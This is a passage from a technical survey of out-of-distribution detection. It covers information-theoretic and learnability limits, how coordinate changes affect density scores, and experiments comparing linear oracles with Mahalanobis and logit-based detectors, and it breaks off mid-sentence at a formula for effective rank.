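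The weak point is the assumption about training. Ordinary classifiers do not minimise this formula directly, and Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that real networks may not compress their inputs fully. For partial loss they use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate when features carry little information. If known and unseen inputs are equally common, the error rate e of any detector satisfies

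−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

where I is the number of bits that the features carry about whether an input is known or unseen. With 0.1 bits, the detector must be wrong at least 31.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%. A small leak of information about the missing coordinate is therefore not enough for reliable detection.

Training without labels does not avoid the problem. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) consider networks that learn from a substitute task, such as recognising that two altered copies come from the same picture. If that task depends only on some properties of the input, and the classes depend only on other, independent properties, then the ideal features contain no information about the classes. Selecting training data from particular classes does not change this.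 In their example, a network trained on unlabelled photographs of faces responded little to the eyebrows and mouth, so its features were poorly suited to detecting an unseen facial expression.

The paper also cites an older theorem by Federici and colleagues, which shows that whenever features lose information about the input, some label can be predicted from the input but not from the features, though that label may never matter to anyone. Yang, Yu and Desell point out that methods trained without labels can do well on common benchmarks, where the unseen images come from a different data set and so differ in many ways besides their class.

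One practical response is to take features from an earlier layer. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) recommends the deepest layer before the parts built only for the known classes, because nothing in training requires later layers to preserve what distinguishes an unknown object. The data-processing inequality only partly supports this choice, since an earlier layer contains at least as much information as a later one but may also contain more noise. The paper also notes that later layers may still hold some of the evidence in a few directions, but that a distance score dilutes it.

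### Density changes with the coordinates

A feature map can also mislead a detector without losing any information. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, study invertible maps, from whose output one can recover the input exactly. Density measures how much probability there is per unit of length, area or volume, so it falls where a map stretches the space and rises where a map squeezes it. For a single coordinate and an increasing map f, the new density is

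p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / f′(x)

where f′(x) is the amount of stretching at x.

If known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the density at 0 is e⁸, or about 2,981, times the density at 4, so a density detector treats 4 as far more novel. Replacing each x with F(x), the probability that a known input is at most x, changes this. F is called the *cumulative distribution function*, and it sends 0 to 0.5 and 4 to 0.99997. The new density is the old density p(x) divided by the slope of F at x, which is also p(x), so it equals 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. A perfect density model of the new values therefore gives 0 and 4 the same score, although F is invertible and the underlying data are the same.

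Other maps can reverse the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any set of scores, some invertible map makes the density at each point equal to its score. The map only has to stretch one coordinate by p(x)/s(x), where p(x) is the original density and s(x) is the chosen score. In the standard normal example, the values between about −0.06 and 0.06 contain 5% of the data. A map can give these values a density of 0.1 and all others a density of 1. A detector that accepts 95% of known inputs would then reject the most ordinary values and accept the value 4.

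Fixing the overall distribution of the features does not prevent this. In two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. The map rotates a region where the data are spread evenly, first transforming the space to create such a region if needed. The rotation is centred on the midpoint between the two points. It is half a turn at their distance from the midpoint and gradually decreases farther out.

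These maps are deliberate worst cases, and nobody trains a network to produce them. They rule out a guarantee that novelty detection will work, but it may still succeed in a particular feature space. An ordinary change of coordinates can also change density scores substantially. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, which changed the logarithm of the density by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per colour value, depending on the image. In earlier research, the average scores of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers under a single model were 1.07 bits apart. The choice of colour coding could therefore determine whether a detector accepts an image.

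Categories raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and the breeds within each species are too, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that records breeds will score every dog as more novel than every cat, while a model that records only species will give them equal scores. The second model is better for detecting other animals, although it keeps less information.

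### One pair of distributions in four coordinate systems

Even in a sensible coordinate system, the exact density of known inputs may not give the best ranking. Li and colleagues use an example in which known and novel inputs both have normal distributions with variance 1, but the known inputs have mean 0 and the novel inputs have mean 2. The density of known inputs is highest at 0 and falls equally on both sides, so a density detector ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and gives −2 and 2 the same score. But 2 is about 7.4 times as likely among novel inputs as among known ones, whereas −2 is about 400 times less likely.

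The AUROC follows from a short calculation. Let X be a random known input and Y a random novel one. The detector ranks the pair correctly if |Y| > |X|, which is true when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both have mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent, so each is positive with probability a = 0.921. The AUROC is

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.855

The best possible ranking uses the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of novel inputs. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that this ratio catches the most novel inputs at every false-alarm rate. Here the ratio is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best detector treats larger values as more novel. It ranks a pair correctly when Y > X, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. At the 95% threshold, it accepts 36% of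 novel inputs, compared with 48% for the density detector.

A worse model of the known data can therefore be a better detector. Li and colleagues shift the mean of the model far to the left of the data. The model fits the known inputs very badly, but its density falls steadily as x rises, and it reaches the best possible AUROC.

Changing the coordinates has similar effects even when the density model is perfect. Each row of the table applies an invertible map to the same data, then scores inputs by the exact density of the transformed known data.

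| Coordinate | Density of known inputs | AUROC of density score |
|---|---|---|
| x | Highest at x = 0, lower on both sides | 0.855 |
| F(x) | The same everywhere | 0.5 |
| F(x − 2) | Falls as x rises | 0.921 |
| log(1 + F(x)) | Rises with x | 0.079 |

The third coordinate works best because it spreads the novel inputs evenly between 0 and 1. With q constant, the ratio q/p depends only on p, so low density and a high likelihood ratio give the same ranking. Scott and Blanchard (2009) showed in *Novelty detection* that rejecting low-density inputs is optimal if novel inputs have a constant density, but can perform arbitrarily badly otherwise. Järve and colleagues prove the corresponding result for AUROC and suggest that a suitable space may always exist. In this example, however, finding the map F(x − 2) required knowing the distribution of the novel inputs. Anyone who uses density in a feature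 space to detect novelty is in effect assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly through that space.

### Maps that lose no information

An invertible map loses no information, but it can still cause a detector to fail by changing which inputs look rare or far away. In all four coordinate systems, the total variation is 0.68 and the best possible AUROC is 0.921. Reaching 0.921 requires the right scoring rule for each system, but the detector's rule is fixed in advance.

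This matters for training methods that try to stop known and unseen inputs from overlapping. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term *feature collapse* for cases in which a network places novel inputs in the same part of the feature space as known ones. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) describes detection as impossible in principle when this happens. The usual remedy is a *bi-Lipschitz* constraint, which keeps distances between features in proportion to distances between inputs, within two limits:

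K_L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖phi(x) − phi(x′)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − x′‖

If K_L is above zero, different inputs cannot have the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the upper limit keeps the map smooth, which helps the network generalise.

The constraint rules out exact overlap but does not ensure that unseen inputs are far from the known classes in feature space. In the example with two coordinates, let phi(x) = (x₁, x₂/100). This map satisfies the constraint with K_L = 0.01 and K_U = 1, and multiplying the second feature by 100 recovers the input. But the unseen class is only 0.06 above the known classes, and the AUROC of the distance to the nearest centre drops from above 0.9999 to about 0.50. Mahalanobis distance fixes this case by rescaling the second feature. It can undo any invertible stretching or rotation that is the same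 throughout the space, but generally not a map such as F, which stretches some parts of the space more than others.

Perfect density does give a guarantee in one situation, when unseen inputs appear only where the density of known inputs is exactly zero. No smooth invertible map can hide these inputs, because it only rescales the density, and zero rescaled is still zero. Le Lan and Dinh mention a concurrent paper that assumes such a separation and so attributes the failures of density detectors to errors in the models. They doubt that the assumption holds for images, since even slight Gaussian noise gives every possible image a density above zero.

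Some scores do not depend on the choice of coordinates. One is the likelihood ratio, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels. But the ratio requires a guess about how unseen inputs are distributed. Dauncey and colleagues avoid this guess by measuring how much a model's log-density for an input would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. The stretching factor does not depend on the parameters, so it drops out here too. Their method instead assumes that a model would have to change more to fit an unfamiliar input, which is plausible but does not follow from the proof of invariance.

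## Proofs about when detection can be learned

Each guarantee so far has depended on an assumption about unseen inputs, such as that they are spread evenly or lie where known inputs never occur. Learning theorists study which assumptions are enough for detection to be learned. This means that an algorithm with enough samples from the known distribution, and none from the unseen one, can get close to the best possible rule for accepting or rejecting new inputs.

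*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) defines a *domain* as a pair (P, Q) of a known and a novel distribution. The algorithm is given a collection of domains that includes the true one, but not which one is true. Assumptions restrict which domains are in the collection. For example, if unseen inputs are assumed to lie more than 0.5 from known ones, the collection contains only pairs that meet this condition.

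If a share α of test inputs is novel, a rule that accepts the inputs in a set A has the *risk*

R(A) = (1 − α)(1 − P(A)) + αQ(A)

The first term counts the known inputs that the rule rejects, and the second counts the novel inputs that it accepts. Suppose 10% of test inputs are novel. A detector that accepts 95% of known inputs and 40% of novel ones has a risk of 0.045 + 0.04 = 0.085. Accepting every input has a risk of 0.1, which is only slightly worse.

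Detection is *uniformly learnable* if, for any error ε and failure probability δ, some number of samples N is enough for every domain in the collection. With N samples, the algorithm's rule must have a risk within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. Detection is *non-uniformly learnable* if the algorithm may decide as it goes how many samples to take. It must eventually stop, but the number of samples can depend on the domain P and have no upper limit across the collection.

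### No score works against every unseen class

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that a developer who knows P exactly and can compute any score from the raw input is still not guaranteed to do better than guessing. For almost any score, some unseen distribution Q differs from P but produces the same distribution of scores.

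1. Group the inputs by score, so that all inputs with the same score are together.
2. Build Q by keeping the total probability of each group and moving it around within the group, for instance onto a few of its members.
3. Scores now have the same distribution under P and Q, so every threshold rejects the same share of both. The AUROC is 0.5.

This theorem extends the proof about feature overlap, because a score is a feature map with one output. It excludes scores that give almost every input its own value, because the proof relies on different inputs sharing a score. Detectors that use such scores can still fail, because any detector will accept an unseen class that lies entirely inside the region it accepts.

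Zhang and colleagues give an example in which known inputs have two independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so their density depends only on distance from the origin. The unseen class is formed by rotating each known input about the origin onto the line x₁ = x₂. Almost no known input lies exactly on that line, but a density detector cannot separate the two classes at all, because rotation leaves each input's distance from the origin unchanged.

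Another score, −|x₁ − x₂|, separates them perfectly because it is highest on the diagonal. But it gives the extreme input (10, −10) a score of −20, which ranks it as more familiar than almost any known input. Each score does well against some unseen classes at the expense of others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify which novel distributions matter before they can compare detectors.

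### Overlap and the unknown share of novel inputs

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that detection is not learnable over the collection of all domains. Their definition requires one rule to be nearly optimal for every proportion α of novel inputs, because a developer rarely knows that proportion in advance. No rule can meet this requirement when known and novel inputs overlap.

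For example, let known inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and novel inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. A good rule accepts everything below 0.5 and rejects everything above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, accepting everything adds 0.5α to the risk and rejecting everything adds 0.5(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are novel, accepting adds 0.05 and rejecting adds 0.45. If 90% are novel, these amounts are reversed. Training samples come only from P and have the same distribution in both cases, so the algorithm cannot determine from them which rule has the lower risk.

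Fang and colleagues simulated this problem with the energy score. The risk of any fixed rule changes linearly with α. If the distributions overlap, the best possible risk bends as α rises, so the detector could not match it for every α. Without overlap, the best possible risk was also linear, which a single rule can match.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to AUROC, so the problem remains even though AUROC does not depend on α. Suppose that x and x′ both occur among known inputs, and that the unseen class might consist entirely of x or entirely of x′. The best ranking puts x first in one case and x′ first in the other, and samples from P do not show which case applies.

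Garov and Chaudhuri give the algorithm α in advance, so overlap alone does not make learning impossible under their definition. Having α in advance makes no difference when some rule has zero risk, because that rule is best for every α.

### Disjoint supports are not enough

The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its inputs can occur. If the known and novel supports are disjoint, a detector that accepts exactly the inputs in the known support has zero risk. Zhang and colleagues accept that no one can test whether the supports are disjoint, but they think the assumption is reasonable for image collections such as CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with infinite samples.

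A perfect rule then exists, but the algorithm still has to find it. Fang and colleagues proved that finding it is impossible in general if the available rules have a finite *VC dimension* (Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension). This is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. The proof also assumes that for every input, at least one rule rejects it, and that there is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

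Ordinary neural networks have a finite VC dimension. For detectors that use fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection with disjoint supports is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, an algorithm can work by accepting only inputs that exactly match a training example, because with enough data the training examples will include nearly every input that occurs. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10^7398 of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

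Garov and Chaudhuri showed that the problem remains with no limit on the rules and no fixed number of samples. A version of their argument uses two kinds of domain:

- known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every novel input is at 2;
- known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for a tiny gap around a point y, and every novel input is at y.

If the gap is a millionth of the interval wide, 1,000 samples from the full interval have a 99.9% chance of missing it. The algorithm therefore usually receives the same data whether or not there is a gap. Taking more samples does not help, because the algorithm must stop at some point and the gap could be narrower still.

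Suppose the algorithm accepts a point between 0 and 1 with probability a, averaged over all the points. If there is no gap, it wrongly rejects a share 1 − a of known inputs, so its risk is at least (1 − α)(1 − a). If there is a gap at y, it accepts the entire novel class with probability about a for a typical y, so its risk is at least about αa. Raising a lowers the first bound and raises the second. Both equal α(1 − α) when a = 1 − α, and for any other a one of them is higher. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) across all such domains. When 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 0.09, while accepting everything has a risk of 0.1.

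This result also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They had proposed that detection is learnable if the rules are simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and some rule does nearly as well as possible on both known and novel inputs. The example needs only rules that accept everything from 0 to 1 except one point. These rules have a VC dimension of 1, and in each domain one of them has zero risk, but the algorithm cannot identify it.

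Even a very good estimate of P may not be enough to detect novel images. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely known images and 10,000 novel ones that should have probability zero. A model that moves 1% of its probability onto the novel images gives each of them a probability of 0.000001, and each known image 0.00000099. Its average log-probability for known images is only 0.01 below that of a perfect model, but its AUROC is 0 because it gives every novel image a higher probability than any known one.

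Zhang and colleagues argue that errors of this kind explain why density models fail on real images, but this is still disputed. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also lists research that attributes the failure to these densities mostly reflecting low-level image properties, which different data sets share.

### A guaranteed gap

Detection becomes learnable if every novel input is more than a fixed distance τ from the known support and the algorithm knows τ. The algorithm can then accept only inputs within τ of a training sample, which rules out every novel input.

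Suppose the inputs are numbers on a line, the training points are 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0, and τ is 0.5. The rule accepts everything from 0.5 to 1.9 and from 2.5 to 3.5. It rejects 2.2, which is 0.8 from the nearest training points, 1.4 and 3.0. This may be a mistake, since 2.2 could belong to a known class that happened to produce no samples nearby. Such mistakes become rarer with more samples, but the rule never accepts a novel input, however few samples it has.

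This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and threshold τ. Fang and colleagues also show that the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues learns a near-optimal rule when there is a fixed gap and the inputs lie in a bounded region.

The proof by Garov and Chaudhuri gives a sufficient number of samples. Divide the region that contains the known inputs into M cells, each no more than τ across. One sample in a cell is enough for the rule to accept the whole cell, and

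N = (M/ε) ln(M/δ)

samples are enough to reach every cell that matters, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the known inputs fit within a stretch of length 4 and τ is 0.5, then M is 8. About 810 samples limit the risk to 5% with 95% probability.

The number of samples grows quickly with the number of features. If the known inputs fit in a square with sides of 4, the same calculation gives about 23,000 samples, and for a ten-dimensional cube it gives about 10^17. These are worst-case figures, and real data often fill much less of the space, but the theorem still guarantees little for network features with hundreds of dimensions.

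Without a limit on the size of the region, a gap gives only non-uniform learnability. This follows from what Garov and Chaudhuri call a no-free-lunch theorem. They define the VC dimension of a collection of domains as the largest number of points that its domains can divide into known and novel in every possible way. If this number is infinite and the collection allows any probability distribution within the supports, uniform learning is impossible.

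For any sample size N, the proof uses 3N points, of which 2N are randomly chosen to be known and the other N are novel. After N samples from the known points, at least N known points remain unseen, along with all N novel ones, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. Rejecting all the unseen points loses at least half of the known inputs, while accepting them all admits every novel input. The expected risk in some domain is therefore at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. If α is 0.1, no algorithm limited to N samples can guarantee a lower expected risk than accepting everything.

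A gap of 0.5 rules this out only if the region's size is also limited, because the region can then hold only a limited number of points more than 0.5 apart. Without that limit, the points 1, 2, 3 and so on could be known or novel in any combination.

### Smoothness and convexity

Garov and Chaudhuri also tested weaker assumptions. All the rows in the table assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
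|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap | Yes | If the known region has a size limit |
| A smooth density for known or novel inputs | Yes | If the known region has a size limit |
| A convex known region | Only on a line | Only on a line |
| A convex known region and a density for known inputs | Yes | Only on a line |

The smoothness condition, called *Hölder continuity*, limits how quickly a density f can change:

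|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ

The algorithm must know C and γ. If the density of novel inputs is smooth, it must be zero in the known region and can rise only gradually outside it. With C = γ = 1 on a line, the density of novel inputs at a distance of 0.1 from a known point is at most 0.1. The stretch within 0.1 of a training sample therefore contains no more than 1% of the novel class, and the algorithm can safely accept inputs there as known. If the density of known inputs is smooth instead, known inputs become rare near the novel region, and the algorithm can reject inputs in low-density areas. Detection is then possible even if the novel class borders the known one.

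A region is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In one dimension, this means that the known region is a single unbroken stretch. With the training points 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0, every input between 1.0 and 3.0 must belong to the known region, so the algorithm accepts 2.2 and rejects 3.3. The gap rule rejected 2.2 and accepted 3.3 with the same data. Each rule is guaranteed never to accept a novel input if its own assumption is true.

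In two or more dimensions, convexity is not enough if most known inputs lie on the boundary of the region. Suppose nearly all of them lie on a circle. The smallest convex region around any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it misses almost all the known inputs. Requiring the known inputs to have a density rules this out, because the boundary then has zero probability.

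### The guarantee belongs to a feature space

The gap is a distance, so it depends on the features. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that known and novel inputs may be far apart in the features of a suitably trained network, but the theorem does not provide a way to obtain such a network.

In Fisher's data, there is a gap of 1.1 cm between the petal lengths of setosa and those of the other two species. If that gap held for all flowers of the three species, a rule trained on the other two could avoid ever accepting a setosa by accepting only flowers whose petal length is within 1 cm of a training flower's. Sepal length alone gives no such guarantee because the ranges overlap, but adding petal length restores it.

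A feature map can also remove the gap without making the supports overlap. Suppose the inputs are positive numbers and the feature map is phi(x) = x/(1 + x). The inputs 10 and 10.6 are 0.6 apart, but their features are only 0.0047 apart. For 100 and 100.6, the difference is 0.00006. The map is invertible, so disjoint supports stay disjoint, but unless the inputs have an upper limit, no fixed gap in the original space guarantees one in the feature space.

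Creating a gap in theory is just as easy. If known inputs lie below 2 and novel ones above it, with no space between them, a map that adds 1 to every value above 2 separates them by 1. But to choose this map, a developer must already know where the known inputs end, which is what the detector was supposed to learn. The developer likewise can't measure the gap from known samples alone, because they show how far known inputs are from one another but not how close an unseen class will come.

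### Pessimistic theorems and working detectors

Garov and Chaudhuri call most earlier theory "highly pessimistic", since detectors perform reasonably well on benchmarks. They suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as a gap, and that benchmarks test something closer to an average case. The theorems let an adversary choose the worst domain for each algorithm. No natural class occupies a single point in the middle of a known one, so the proofs are little help in estimating how often a wildlife detector will miss a new species.

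The theorems establish that no amount of known data can replace an assumption about the unseen classes. This is consistent with detectors' success on benchmarks, because a good result is evidence that a suitable assumption held for the classes and features tested. How far this evidence applies to another class depends on how closely that class resembles the ones tested, which cannot be determined from known samples.

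The positive theorems do not fully explain the success of existing detectors, as Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge. Their algorithms must be given a gap or smoothness limit in advance, whereas developers usually choose a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs. Fang and colleagues present their results as theoretical support for the maximum-softmax and energy scores. The results show that a large enough network with such a score can learn a good rule under certain conditions, but not that ordinary classifier training will find it. Their guarantee for images covers far novelties, which differ in both class and style. They leave near novelties as an open question and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

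Another possibility, which Garov and Chaudhuri propose studying, is to give the detector a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. This could at least help to estimate α. If none of thousands of training points fell near 2.2, fifty test inputs there would be much stronger evidence of an unseen class than one.

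## Experiments on whether learned features separate unseen classes

The proofs don't show how often the features of known and unseen classes overlap in practice. To measure this, Li and colleagues trained a classifier, which they call an *oracle*, using only the features a network had already learned. Unlike a normal novelty detector, the oracle was trained on labelled examples of both known and novel inputs. If it still confuses the two groups, a better scoring rule for the same features will probably not help much.

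The experiment used two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The novel images came from three data sets. ImageNet-OOD contains photographs of classes outside those 1,000, taken from ImageNet's larger parent collection. Textures contains images of surfaces with labels such as "striped", and iNaturalist contains photographs of wild species. For each network and data set, the oracle learned a linear rule, a weighted sum of the features, and Li and colleagues calculated the rule's AUROC on held-out images.

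They then split the error of the Mahalanobis detector, meaning the amount by which its AUROC falls short of 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector has an AUROC of 0.75, the same detector restricted to the most useful features reaches 0.85, and the oracle reaches 0.92. The total error of 0.25 has three parts:

- 0.08 comes from *indistinguishable features*, because the oracle makes this error too;
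- 0.10 comes from *irrelevant features*, because the error disappears when they do;
- 0.07 has other causes.

The oracle could not cleanly separate known from novel images on difficult data sets such as ImageNet-OOD, where the error from indistinguishable features was above 0.05 even with the largest network that Li and colleagues tested.

In a much smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). It classified 95% of test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537 for dogs, because their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The network did not need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs in order to tell cats from trucks. The plot showing this overlap covers only the two directions in which the features vary most, so cats and dogs may still have differed in another direction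 that the detector failed to use.

### Irrelevant features

Li and colleagues used *principal components* to find the most useful features. Principal components are the directions along which a set of feature vectors varies most, ordered by variance.

1. Pool the features of known and novel images and find their principal components.
2. Keep the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components.
3. Run the Mahalanobis detector on each reduced set, and choose the number of components that gives the highest AUROC.

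This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle.

No real detector could do this, because both the components and their number depend on the novel images. The choice also failed to transfer to other datasets. With ViT-S/16, the top 32 components for ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only known data. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved detection with the ResNets, but with the transformers they made little difference or worsened it.

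Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same kind of gap in other networks. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, a linear oracle reached 0.953, while the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.635. For a language model trained on newsgroup messages, with the Mac hardware group held out, the figures were 0.91 and 0.57. Gaps this large were unusual. Among 24 pairs of standard image data sets, only the CIFAR-100 case had an oracle score of at least 0.95 and a score below 0.65 for the better detector.

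### Better density models can be worse detectors

Li and colleagues also treated the Mahalanobis detector as a density model, using the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. They deliberately made the model worse by mixing its covariance matrix Σ with the identity matrix I, which treats all features as independent and equally variable. As the mixture moved from Σ towards I, the model fitted held-out known images less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. With real features, a better fit can therefore come with worse detection, as in the one-dimensional example with two normal distributions.

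Balachandran offers an explanation based on how the detector weights each direction. If a novel class differs from a known one by Δ along a direction with variance λ, the difference adds Δ² to the squared plain distance and Δ²/λ to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis detector therefore gives low-variance directions much more weight, which helps only if novel classes differ from known ones along those directions.

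To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a known class has one feature with variance 4 and 100 features with variance 0.01, all independent and normally distributed. The mean of one novel class differs from that of the known class by 4 in the high-variance feature. The mean of another differs by 0.5 in a single low-variance feature. Both novel classes have the same variances as the known class.

| Where the novel class differs | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, plain distance |
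|---|---|---|
| High-variance feature | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| One low-variance feature | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Known inputs are enough to determine all 101 variances, but not which row of the table applies. In Balachandran's tests, an average of 86% to 94% of the difference lay in the 10% of directions with the highest variance. Moving towards plain distance improved AUROC in most cases, by up to 0.08. Those tests used measurements of how a network reacts when parts of it are switched off, so they support the explanation but don't prove that it accounts for the ImageNet result.

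A poor fit does not generally help novelty detection. Li and colleagues also trained density models of different sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The worst-fitting models detected novelty badly, and AUROC rose as fit improved, then eventually fell. They also scored images by the training loss of a modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer. This worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed on Textures. The model had never trained on such texture images, but it could often restore them after the researchers added noise.

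### Could a non-linear detector beat the oracle?

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible and conclude that no feature-based method can remove it. The experiment does not establish this, because the oracle is linear. If a single feature has two known classes centred at −3 and 3 and an unseen class centred at 0, all with variance 1, a linear rule can only rank inputs in increasing or decreasing order of the feature, so its AUROC is 0.5. Ranking inputs by distance to the nearest known centre gives an AUROC of 0.93. The limit depends on the total variation between the known and novel features, and a linear oracle may fall well short of it.

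The oracle matched or beat the best of six common detectors, several of them non-linear, on ImageNet-OOD in all 12 networks that Li and colleagues compared. This only weakly supports their claim, because the detectors, unlike the oracle, had no novel examples to learn from. A fairer test would give a non-linear classifier the same labelled examples as the linear one.

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) ran this test in *MOOD* on networks that predict the properties of crystalline materials. They held out groups such as carbides or cubic crystals as novel, then trained a linear oracle and a small neural network to separate known from novel materials using the learned features. Across 264 combinations of task, network and held-out group, AUROC averaged 0.543 for the linear oracle and 0.542 for the small neural network. The two classifiers' scores were also close on individual combinations, differing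 by an average of 0.023.

When the network had learned to predict refractive index or shear modulus (resistance to twisting and sliding), the linear oracle averaged 0.60 and came close to 1 for some groups, while 15 ordinary detectors averaged 0.52. When it had learned one of the other three properties, both oracles averaged about 0.50, and the non-linear one never exceeded 0.629. In these three tasks, the linear oracle stayed within 0.02 of chance even when the known and novel materials had clearly different chemical compositions. Neither oracle could recover this difference from the features, although it was present in the input.

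Yu and colleagues attribute this to what each task requires. Refractive index depends heavily on composition, whereas a network may be able to predict bulk modulus (resistance to compression) from summary properties such as density and average bond stiffness. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because shear modulus also measures stiffness and the oracle did find a signal for it. The networks predicted quantities rather than classes, so the close match between linear and non-linear oracles may not hold for image classifiers.

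Other research gives mixed evidence on how much a non-linear oracle adds. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that small neural networks classified CIFAR images better than linear rules given the same features, especially those from the third-to-last layer. However, that experiment tested classification of known classes, not detection of new ones. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found the reverse with language-model features and only 300 examples. The linear rule had a median advantage of 0.015 over a small neural network and 0.068 over a kernel classifier. A non-linear oracle can therefore fail because it has too little data, even when the features contain a usable difference. Li and colleagues' figure is best read as an estimate of the error that remains after linear separation, and the true minimum may be lower.

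### Label uncertainty is not novelty

Scores based on logits can't recover what the features lack. They can also make an input look novel when it clearly belongs to one or more known classes, because the classifier is unsure which one to choose. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects with valid labels, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and confirmed that classifiers were much less certain about them than about other known images. Logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 in separating these images from ImageNet-OOD.

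Classifiers can also label novel inputs confidently. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with confidence in the same range as for real trucks. With ImageNet classifiers, logit-based scores did no better than chance at detecting images from the "striped" class of the Textures dataset.

These failures are common at the usual threshold. Across 14 ImageNet networks and the same three novel data sets, the maximum-softmax score had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. Averages for the maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities) were also above 60%. Results depended heavily on the network and data set. The maximum-softmax score accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-18, but 48% of Textures images with the largest transformer. More recent detectors have the same difficulty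 with near novelties. When Rozumnyi and colleagues took novel images from ImageNet's own validation set, even the best detector for each supervised network accepted most of them at the 95% threshold.

Li and colleagues report similar results for BART, a language model. It had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. At the 95% threshold, four logit-based scores accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of sentence pairs from the SNLI data set, which is what guessing would achieve. For the QNLI data set, they report 83% to 88% in the paper's table but at least 92% in its text.

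The SNLI result is weak evidence about unseen classes. SNLI's sentence pairs come from image captions but have the same three labels as the training data, so it is reasonable for a system to accept them if it can label them correctly. QNLI is a better test because its task is different, pairing questions with text from Wikipedia.

### Why training produces overlap

Classifiers normally learn by minimising *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct known class. A feature lowers this loss only if it helps to identify that class. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example similar to the earlier two-coordinate one. Only the first of two measurements affects the label, so the best classifier ignores the second, even when its value is 1,000 standard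 deviations from the average.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the second measurement means. With the same training labels, it could be a medical test result, where such an extreme value should raise an alarm, or the temperature of a distant planet, which the network is right to ignore.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how much variation networks keep. They trained ResNet-50 networks, which have 2,048 features, on eight collections that each cover one kind of image, such as tissue slides, satellite pictures or yoga poses. Their measure, *effective rank*, estimates how many directions the features really use. If λ̂ᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i, the effective rank is

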